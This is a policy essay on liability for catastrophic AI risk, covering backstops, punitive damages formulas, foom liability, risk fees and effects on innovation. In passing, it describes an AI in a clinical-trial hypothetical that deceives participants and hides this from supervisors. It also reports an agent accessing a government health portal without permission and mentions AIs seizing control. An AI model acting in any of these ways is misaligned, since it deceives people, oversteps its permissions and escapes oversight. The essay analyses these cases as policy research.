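A government could also demand safety measures in return for its protection. Kierans and colleagues think a cap like the nuclear industry's could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body certifying their practices. They caution that capping what a company pays does not limit the harm it might do. If certification missed a serious danger, the public would suffer the accident and pay for most of the damage.

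### Private profits and public losses

Critics of backstops object that companies keep the profits from a risky technology while taxpayers cover the losses. Tran questions whether governments should use public money to support private AI companies at all. Vaccination and renewable energy have clear public benefits that may justify public compensation schemes, but Tran doubts that the same is true of every use of AI.

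Charging for the backstop would answer part of this objection. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer's liability stops at $200 billion. If the government covers the rest, a fair annual fee is:

1/10,000 × ($1 trillion − $200 billion) = $80 million

If the developer pays this amount, taxpayers break even on average. But if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the fee should be $800 million, and taxpayers are subsidizing the developer by $720 million a year. The 55-fold range in estimates of the nuclear subsidy suggests that errors of this size are quite possible. Developers would also lobby for a low fee, while taxpayers might not notice the cost until after a disaster.

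Refusing to create a backstop wouldn't necessarily protect taxpayers. If AI developers expect a rescue like Tepco's, they already have a backstop and pay nothing for it. An official one would at least let the government charge them a fee and inspect them before an accident, and require them to repay public money from later profits.

A temporary backstop may be difficult to end. According to Heyes, Congress expected the nuclear industry to need Price-Anderson for about ten years, but the current law lets the government extend its protection to new reactors until 108 years after the act passed. Congress did, however, replace the government's original $500 million with the industry's money. An AI law could schedule a similar change by lowering the public share as developers' revenue or insurance coverage grew.

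An American backstop might cover only losses in the United States, which would leave out victims abroad. Under an international treaty, member countries help pay for each other's nuclear accidents. For an accident in the United States, the treaty would currently add only about $57 million to the $16.3 billion available at home, according to the NRC. Tran argues that governments would have to cooperate to compensate victims of AI disasters across borders, but expects competition over AI to make that difficult.

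## Extinction and other harms that no court could compensate

A government backstop could cover a loss of several hundred billion dollars, or perhaps a few trillion. But no government, insurer or developer could pay for human extinction, and no court would remain to order payment. A liability cap that rises with potential harm therefore fails where that harm is greatest, so several authors have proposed charging developers for the risk instead of the harm.

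### The price of 8 billion lives

American regulators put a dollar value on preventing a death so they can judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan gives the figure as about $10 million. It reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

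Some agencies now value a life at about $13 million. For 8 billion people, that comes to roughly $100 quadrillion, or more than 800 years of world output. This total is far above the $600 trillion at the top of the range from Stix and colleagues, and it still leaves out everyone who would have been born later. A liability cap at 10% of this total would be $10 quadrillion, which is no different in practice from no cap.

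The figure is more useful for a small chance of extinction. A 1 in 1 million chance has an expected loss of $100 billion, which a large company could conceivably pay. In an example Weil gave Filan, a developer has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a model that carries this risk. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion, half of humanity's expected loss. The developer's owners would die too, but their lives are a tiny part of the loss, so they might still go ahead.

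Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any enforceable judgment or insurance to cover, and extinction is the extreme case. A disaster that people survived could still destroy the courts or bankrupt the company responsible. If each life is valued at $10 million, an AI system that killed a million people would do about $10 trillion of harm.

### Charging for a catastrophe after a smaller accident

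*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for uninsurable risks. A court would award them when a model caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as the harm it did.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The system clearly had goals that its owners did not intend, and a system with larger ambitions might have hidden them until it could do far more damage.

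Suppose the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

### Working out the award

The $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full risk only if a lawsuit like this one was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 10, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award therefore has to be larger when small accidents are less likely:

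punitive award = expected catastrophic loss ÷ probability of the smaller accident

A hypothetical model has a 1% chance of a failure that does $100 million of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million, so the award after the smaller failure would be $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion. The developer has a 1% chance of paying it, so its expected payment equals the expected catastrophic loss.

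Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* has a fuller formula for dividing the money among victims:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss.
- CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is related to the uninsurable risk.
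- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

In the invented case, N is $100 million and CT is 1% of that, or $1 million. If all the victims sue together, CP is $100 million. With only one type of injury, EP equals EA, and the formula again gives $10 billion.

CT is easy to get wrong. Weil defines it as expected harm, but suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. In the hypothetical case, using actual harm would make CT $100 million instead of $1 million. The award would fall to $100 million, and the developer would expect to pay for only 1% of the catastrophic risk. A statute would need to specify whether to use expected or actual harm.

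EP and EA make punitive damages larger for the most worrying kinds of failure. If the precautions that would halve a plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose half of a model's expected compensable harm comes from deceiving people, with an EP of 1, and half from arithmetic mistakes, with an EP of 0.2. EA, the average, is then 0.6, and victims of deception would receive 83% of the punitive damages, while victims of arithmetic mistakes would receive 17%.

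The next table shows how different precautions would affect the developer in the invented case, assuming that juries estimated every risk correctly.

| Precaution | Chance of small failure | Chance of catastrophe | Award after a small failure | Expected punitive payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Halves small failures only | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 | $20 billion | $100 million |
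| Halves catastrophes only | 1% | 1 in 200,000 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Eliminates small failures only | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | None | $0 |

The third row shows the result Weil wants, because the developer saves $50 million by making a catastrophe less likely. The second row shows that the developer can't reduce its punitive payments just by having fewer small failures. But if it eliminates them completely, as in the last row, it pays nothing for the catastrophic risk, even though that risk hasn't changed.

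### Would the Constitution allow a $10 billion award?

In the invented case, the punitive award is 100 times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensatory damages and wrote that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. At a ratio of nine to one, the award would be $900 million, and the developer would expect to pay $9 million for a $100 million risk.

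The single-digit ratio is only a guide. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the company's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But the company had acted in bad faith. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. An award for a catastrophe that might have killed millions of other people could face the same objection.

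American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil told Filan that either would be hard to prove in most AI cases and that courts probably wouldn't drop the requirement on their own. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer, reckless or not, escapes liability, but courts have not adopted their rule.

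Weil replies that legislatures could act instead. A state could abolish the recklessness requirement by statute, for AI alone or for all cases. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that companies have fair notice of a punishment. It is much less clear that notice alone would justify a ratio of 100 to 1.

Ramakrishnan thinks the existing rule might be easier to meet than Weil suggests. A developer that released a model and then argued in its defense that it had no way to reduce the risk of dangerous behavior would, Ramakrishnan writes, "invite a punitive damages award." That would help in the worst cases, but not against a developer that took every known precaution and still created a large risk.

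### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil's plan depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil writes that if there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, the limit is 10 times that loss.

| Small accidents expected per catastrophe | Award for risking a $10 trillion loss | Award for risking extinction |
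|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 trillion | $10 quadrillion |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 trillion |
| 100,000 | $100 million | $1 trillion |

The plan could therefore work for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, but developers could not pay the award for extinction unless small accidents were extremely common. Keeping each award below $200 billion, roughly what Anthropic could raise, would require at least 500,000 related accidents for every extinction. Punitive damages would still discourage some risk-taking, but developers would bear only a small part of the risk.

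Filan raised a related worry that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, without any small failures in between. Weil replied that some systems would probably pursue only a short-term goal, as in the clinical trial, even if they would be caught afterwards, and that others might try to seize control and fail. Even if a particular model would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer couldn't be sure which one it had built.

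Developers also respond to the awards they expect, so liability for small accidents can deter them before any happen, but only if they think such accidents are likely. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that developers would have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes that were unlikely to be preceded by warnings. Weil suggests that insurance requirements could also help here, since an insurer might worry about a danger that the developer dismissed.

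### Asking a jury for the chance of disaster

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil suggests listing the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and testing each one. Suppose experts believe there is a 10% chance that a model could design a dangerous virus and get someone to make it, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would do so if it could. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000, so a virus that would do $10 trillion of damage adds $100 million to the expected loss. The total for all the scenarios is a minimum, because the experts will have missed some.

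Tests of a model can't easily distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from 1 in 100,000, yet the first would make the award ten times as large. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise estimates that vary widely. Trout also doubts that such unreliable estimates would make developers more careful, because they might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research.

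Weil's first reply is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and a jury makes its estimate with more information, after seeing how a model failed. This advantage is limited, because the jury must estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. The failure can show experts which scenarios to examine and what the developer should have noticed, but jurors shouldn't rate an accident as more probable just because one happened, and they may find that hard to avoid.

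Weil's second reply is that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. If the correct award is $10 billion, it makes no difference if half of all juries award $1 billion and the other half $19 billion. But if the developer can pay only $15 billion before going bankrupt, its average payment falls to $8 billion, because the high awards no longer fully offset the low ones.

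### A reason to hide small failures

If a $100 million accident can lead to a $10 billion award, a developer has a strong reason not to look for accidents or disclose them. Ordinary negligence liability already gives companies some reason not to investigate risks, and van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that strict liability could reduce this problem.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. Strict liability removes one of the developer's defenses, so evidence that its model caused the harm is more damaging. A developer might even prefer to publish a model's weights, since victims would then struggle to prove which model an attacker had used. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer may have records of the attack. Weil's published reply to van der Merwe and colleagues does not address concealment, which matters more for Weil's plan than for ordinary liability because the penalties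 are much larger.

Private settlements could also undermine the plan. Weil has suggested putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Suppose the victims in the invented case would receive 10% of the $10 billion award, plus $100 million for their losses. If they settled for $2 billion, they would get almost twice the $1.1 billion they would receive by winning. The developer would save $8.1 billion, and the fund would get nothing.

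Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired such investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would be enough and considers regulation necessary partly for this reason.

### Would the Medicare breach qualify?

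In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own) broke into an Australian government website with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it reached both public and non-public files.

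In both the breach and Weil's clinical trial example, an AI system given an ordinary task did something it had no permission to do. A jury could reasonably ask what a more capable agent with the same tendency might do inside the network of a hospital or power company.

Nobody seems to have suffered a loss that a court would compensate. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Under Weil's formula, a plaintiff with no loss gets no punitive damages, however alarming the failure. If the government could recover $1 million for its investigation, a ratio of 100 to 1 would produce $100 million, but the award would depend more on the cost of the investigation than on the danger. Weil's plan is not law in Australia or anywhere else. Information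 Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) covers the debate about who should pay when an agent goes rogue.

The breach also shows how long a developer can take to report a failure. OpenAI notified the Australian agency on September 10, 12 weeks after the access on June 18, according to EconoTimes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). There is no public evidence that fear of liability caused the delay, but a possible punitive award of $100 million would probably not have encouraged OpenAI to report the breach sooner.

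### Hanson's formula for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar plan before Weil. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, is concerned with "foom," a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control and it kills everyone. Hanson considers this unlikely, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and cost little if it wasn't. Developers would be strictly liable, carry insurance and pay:

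D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total damages and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1, both of which lawmakers would choose. N is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI improved itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it carelessly
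- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. For an accident that did $100 million of harm, the developer would owe $110 million if the accident met none of the conditions, about $3 billion if it met three, and about $722 billion if it met all eight.

Because of M, the formula can also produce a large award after a failure that causes hardly any measurable harm. If a court found that the Medicare breach caused a small harm and counted two conditions, such as acting as an agent and stealing property, OpenAI would owe about $90 million.

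Hanson wanted a set formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree, that they don't all deserve equal weight, and that the damages correspond only loosely to the size of the risk. Small changes to the formula can also change the damages greatly. If all eight conditions are met, reducing F from 3 to 2 would cut them from $722 billion to $28 billion. But Hanson's formula doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction, and a jury could probably count conditions more consistently than it could tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

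A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *foom liability*, objected that liability is for harms rather than risks. Both plans do require an actual harm before anyone pays, but unlike in ordinary tort law, the amount depends mostly on harm that never happened.

### Trout's fee for uninsurable risks

Trout would charge developers before any accident. Developers who train models above a certain amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would have to join a government insurance program and pay a fee for each training run. A model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost its developer $100 million, the same as the expected payment under Weil's plan. But the developer would be certain to pay, and the government wouldn't have to wait for a smaller accident to collect.

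A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely it was. Developers would have to take part because they know things about their models that outsiders don't. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

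Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1 in 10,000. On average, the experts predict that 20% will say yes, but 35% do. The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

- yes: ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20) = 0.56
- no: ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80) = −0.21

Those who said yes earn more. The method works because people tend to overestimate how many others share their view, so an expert who believes the answer is yes will usually expect yes to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. If most others answer honestly, that expert can expect to earn the most by answering yes.

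Developers also have a reason to lie, because a lower estimate would reduce their fees. Trout's solutions include surveying mostly independent experts, ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, and heavily fining developers that coordinate their answers. The fees could help pay for safety research, and the government could contribute more to projects that several developers supported.

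The survey could get experts to answer honestly, but if they all shared the same mistaken belief about a risk that nobody had observed, it would reward them for repeating it. Trout criticizes the old fees for government protection of nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power. Trout's own fee would have a similar weakness, since it would depend heavily on effective compute.

Weil prefers liability to a tax partly because AI has no unit to tax like a ton of carbon dioxide, which does about the same damage whoever emits it.

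For extinction, the fee would be a tax on risk rather than insurance, because the government could never pay a claim, as Trout acknowledges. If extinction is valued at $100 quadrillion, the fee for a model with a 1 in 1 million chance of causing it would be $100 billion. At 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $10 trillion, and nobody would train the model. When the possible loss is this large, charging for the full risk amounts to banning any model whose risk is more than tiny.

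### Liability or prior approval?

A government could also require developers to show that a model is safe enough before they train or release it, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs before companies can sell them. Like Trout's fee, prior approval can apply before any accident has happened. It also does not depend on whether the developer could pay for the harm.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better. The table applies them to extreme AI risks.

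| Factor | Which one it favors | Extreme AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, if companies know more than regulators | Developers know more, which favors liability |
| Whether companies could pay for the harm | Regulation, if they couldn't | They couldn't, which favors regulation |
| Whether victims might fail to sue | Regulation, if many wouldn't | After extinction nobody could, which favors regulation |
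| Administrative costs | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm occurs | Liability costs less, but the savings are small compared with the possible loss |

The second and third factors are much stronger here than in most industries. A driver who causes a crash might be able to pay for only part of the harm, but a developer that caused human extinction could pay for none of it. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough alone and that using both is generally better.

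In the 2024 article, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung reached a similar view. They would use liability to fill gaps until there was proper regulation, and then to support that regulation, but if they had to choose one they would probably choose regulation. One of their main reasons is the judgment-proof problem.

Weil replied that punitive damages could overcome this problem and that liability should be the main way to govern AI risk, because regulators know less than developers and would have to judge the danger before seeing a model fail. Regulators can require known safety practices, but they are poorly placed to make companies look for new ones. Weil also argues that no rules short of a worldwide ban on building much more capable models could currently guarantee safety from them. Even so, Weil has said that an approval system like the FDA's might be needed as a backstop if small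 accidents turn out to be rare.

Ramakrishnan applies to AI the finding that limited assets weaken strict liability more than negligence. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer release, because that choice might persuade a jury that it was careful. Weil's punitive damages would also favor the safer release, but only if a smaller accident was likely to happen first.

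A company already facing a ruinous lawsuit may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that, with little left to lose, it could race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. A punitive award worth nearly everything a developer owned could have the same effect.

Ramakrishnan wrote in a 2024 newspaper article that detailed safety regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, Ramakrishnan believed they were appearing and called for giving government officials or independent experts the power to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt.

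Regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and extinction would cost $100 quadrillion, the model would be worth approving only if its chance of causing extinction was below 1 in 10 million. The FAA uses the same cut-off for rocket launches. No test of an AI model can measure a chance that small, so an approval decision would rest on expert judgment, as Trout's fee and a jury's award would.

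## Whether higher limits would slow innovation

Approval rules, fees and liability all make it more expensive to release an AI model, so developers might release fewer. That would be an improvement if the dangers of the models they held back outweighed the benefits. Critics of high liability limits worry that society would also lose models that were worth the risk.

### When other people get most of the benefit

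A doctor might pay a few dollars for an AI model's help with a diagnosis that saves a patient's life, but the developer cannot charge for most of what the patient gains. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is inefficient in such cases because a company bears all the costs of an activity but receives only part of the benefits. The part it doesn't receive is likely to be especially large for a general-purpose technology such as the internet or AI.

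Each of two hypothetical models would earn its developer $200 million before any damages and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer is strictly liable and could pay the damages in full.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Benefit to other people | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected harm | $500 million | $500 million |
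| Net benefit to society | $700 million | −$200 million |
| Developer's expected result with no cap | −$300 million | −$300 million |
| Developer's expected result with a $300 billion cap | $50 million | $50 million |

With unlimited liability, the developer releases neither model, and society loses the $700 million that Model A would have been worth. With the cap, it releases both. Society is better off with the cap in this example, but it would not be if there were four models like B for every one like A.

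In theory, a harm-scaled cap could tell the two models apart. A release is worth making if its total benefit exceeds the expected harm. If the developer receives a share s of the benefit and its cap is a fraction k of the potential harm, it will release the model when:

s × benefit > k × expected harm

When k equals s, the developer makes the right choice. It receives one-sixth of Model A's total benefit, so its cap would be $167 billion. It would expect to pay $83 million and would go ahead. It receives two-thirds of Model B's benefit, so it would expect to pay $333 million and would hold the model back. But to set this cap, a regulator would have to predict every model's benefits as well as its harm. The lower cap would also weaken the developer's incentive to take care.

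Ramakrishnan uses the argument about benefits to defend a negligence standard, not a cap on liability. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing after a disaster, so it would release Model A. It would also release Model B, unless it expected a court to find releasing it unreasonable.

### Liability can also make a model less useful

A developer that does release a model still has to decide which questions the model should answer. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, users ask about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most have innocent reasons, but a few might use the answer to harm themselves.

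Suppose these answers are worth $10 million a year to users, earn the developer $1 million and cause $3 million in expected harm. Society gains $8 million if the model answers, but under strict liability the developer loses $2 million, so it trains the model to refuse. Ramakrishnan adds that developers might avoid whole markets for the same reason. A company that sells chatbots to the public will have some users with serious mental health problems, and could face many more lawsuits than one that sells only to businesses.

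A high cap would not help with any of this. Each injury would be far smaller than $300 billion, so the developer would owe the same amount with or without the cap.

### Would subsidies work better than a cap?

Weil regards letting developers escape part of the cost of their risks as a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy" for innovation. The subsidy is poorly targeted in the example above, where the $300 billion cap saves the developer $350 million in expected damages on each model, even though Model A does ten times as much good for other people. Weil would keep developers fully liable and have the government reward useful work directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A $400 million grant for Model A would make it worth releasing without making Model B profitable.

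Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could aim subsidies so precisely, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. A general grant would not solve the medicine problem. With an extra $100 million, the developer would still lose $2 million by letting the model answer questions about medicine, so it would take the grant and train the model to refuse. Only a payment tied to answering those questions would change its decision.

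These are good objections to relying on subsidies, but the first applies equally to a cap, which is no better a way to identify the useful models. Weil's position also has a gap. Weil writes that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This is true if the developer receives all the benefits, or if a subsidy makes up the difference. If Congress imposed the liability but never paid the subsidy, Model A would not be released.

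Another reply is that a developer whose models never hurt anyone pays no damages, however high the limit. Weil and Arnold think excessive litigation is least worrying for extreme risks, where the event that triggers liability is rare and easy to recognize. They worry more about litigation in fields such as health care, where people often get hurt even when everyone has been careful.

A company can lose a lot of money defending itself against claims that fail. Viscusi describes how the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its Copper-7 contraceptive device against four lawsuits. The device had annual sales of only $11 million, so Searle stopped selling it. A cap on damages would have made no direct difference, because Searle spent the money on legal fees.

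### What happened to research spending

Economists have studied liability and innovation mainly in manufacturing and medicine. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compares large American manufacturers in the 1980s. It measures each company's liability by the cost of its liability insurance, and looks at its spending on research and development (R&D) relative to sales.

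At low and moderate liability costs, companies facing more liability did more research, but at very high costs they did less. At the average level of liability in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to design products that would lead to fewer lawsuits.

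The comparison covers different companies at one time, so it cannot easily show which factor caused the other. Companies that invent a lot may face more lawsuits because their products are new. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, acknowledges that causation is hard to sort out, and adds that consumers may not have valued the extra safety enough to pay for it. The turning point also depends on liability costs as a share of sales among manufacturers in the 1980s, so it does not show what dollar cap would be too high for an AI developer.

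### When malpractice caps reduced innovation

Caps on damages can reduce innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that state malpractice reforms limiting health care providers' liability significantly reduced patenting of medical devices.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they put the drop at about 14% for medical instruments in states with caps on noneconomic damages, using data from 1985 to 2005. In their explanation, a surgeon who fears a lawsuit may pay for a monitor that reduces the risk of an error. Once damages are capped, the surgeon has less reason to buy it, so inventors have less reason to develop it.

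Two checks support this explanation. The effect was much larger in surgery and orthopedics, where malpractice claims are common, than in dentistry and optics, where it was small and statistically insignificant. The caps also had no effect on patents for nonmedical measuring instruments, which should have changed too if something else had reduced invention in those states. However, the caps did not seem to affect the number of top-quality patents, so the loss in useful technology may have been less than 14%.

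This suggests that holding hospitals, banks and other users of AI liable could increase demand for safer models. It is weaker evidence about developers' own liability, because the caps protected the people who used the devices, not the companies that made them.

### When DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

The clearest evidence that liability can hurt innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after problems with its jaw implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a type of plastic and had far more money. Breast implant patients also sued silicone suppliers. Large suppliers responded by withdrawing from the implant market, including parts of it unrelated to jaws or breasts.

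Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, examined all medical device patents granted on US applications filed between 1985 and 1995. They compared patenting of implants such as heart valves and artificial joints, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patenting of non-implant devices. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of the other devices.

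Patients' loss of confidence in implants probably does not fully explain the decline. American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which served the same patients but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, although their figure does not subtract any benefit from having fewer faulty implants.

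In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo describe their analysis of the recovery as illustrative, so the recovery is weaker evidence than the original fall.

DuPont's own research barely suffered. Polymer patents did not fall significantly, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. The smaller companies that depended on those suppliers were harmed instead.

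### Would AI developers behave like DuPont?

Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many industries. If a medical start-up built a diagnostic tool on the developer's model, injured the tool's users and went bankrupt, the victims would look for a richer company to sue, such as the developer. Foreseeing this, the developer might decide that the start-up's business was not worth the risk and cut off its access to the model.

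On this evidence, high liability could harm AI start-ups in risky fields even if OpenAI and Google kept training new models at the same pace. That harm would be particularly unfortunate in medicine, where the benefits that developers don't capture as profit may be largest.

But the comparison has limits. DuPont supplied an ordinary material and could do little to make a jaw implant safer, while an AI developer can change how its model behaves. DuPont also earned very little from implants. A developer could drop one medical customer as easily as DuPont did, but it couldn't avoid all AI liability without giving up its main business.

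The implant and malpractice studies also involve much smaller losses, because they are about lawsuits over injuries to individual patients. A $200 billion cap would not affect any lawsuit like these. If the aim is to ensure that developers don't stop serving hospitals, an exemption like the one Congress gave material suppliers is more relevant than a cap on catastrophic damages. No study has measured how innovation changes when a company's maximum liability rises from $20 billion to $1 trillion.

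### Slower innovation or safer innovation?

A company facing lawsuits might stop inventing, or it might work on making its products safer. Either response could reduce the number of new products for a while, so researchers have to look at what companies are developing as well as how many products they release.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits over a type of device, its chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new device of that type fell by about 40%. A 20% yearly chance, for instance, would have fallen to 12%. Each set of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average.

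The companies' patenting did not slow, though, and new products in other categories were unaffected. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were less likely than earlier ones to be associated with deaths and injuries. Seven years is a long delay for patients waiting for a new device, but the pattern looks more like a temporary slowdown and a shift toward safety than an end to innovation.

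Weil expects strict liability to cause a similar shift in AI, as developers look for new precautions. If a developer delayed a model by three months to develop a better defense against misuse, a count of model releases would not measure the benefit.

Liability can also lead companies to keep selling an old product even when a new one would be safer, because courts, Viscusi finds, tend to treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones. An AI system that made half as many diagnostic errors as doctors could still lead to more lawsuits if its errors were ones that no doctor would make.

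Developers may also underinvest in safety because they don't capture all of its benefits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem with a developer that supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition encourages the agencies to spend on safety, but the developer may still spend too little. In this analysis, minimum safety standards increase safety, although strict ones can slow adoption or make the developer leave the market. The paper covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

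### Start-ups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that liability could leave the market to a "liability cartel" of large companies rich enough to survive constant lawsuits. It suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages for AI claims. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

A high cap would do very little for a start-up worth $50 million, which cannot lose more than that. In this respect, unlimited liability favors start-ups, because a large competitor has much more to lose from the same disaster. A cap would have to be below $50 million to protect the start-up, and would then leave victims with very little.

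Legal costs are a more serious threat. Spending $5 million to defend a lawsuit would cost the start-up 10% of its value even if it won, but would barely affect Google. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect if premiums were high. Some of a16z's other proposals, such as ways for courts to dismiss weak claims early, address legal costs directly. The firm also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. A developer 10% responsible for a $100 million loss would then owe $10 million, even if the other defendants were bankrupt.

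a16z also suggests a deadline after which nobody can sue over a product, based partly on a 1994 law for small aircraft. That law exempted manufacturers from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*). Companies replace AI models much sooner than airplanes, so lawmakers would presumably choose a shorter deadline. But people can keep using published model weights indefinitely, so a short deadline could expire while the model was still doing harm.

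### Open-weight models

The argument about uncaptured benefits is strongest for developers that publish their models' weights. They may earn almost nothing from the people who download a model, even when those people build products with it. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and that open release might prevent a few companies from controlling the most advanced AI.

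Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, strict liability could make the original developer pay, even though it had no control over the university's work. The developer might then refuse to share its weights with universities. a16z prefers to presume that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to do, partly because this would protect open release.

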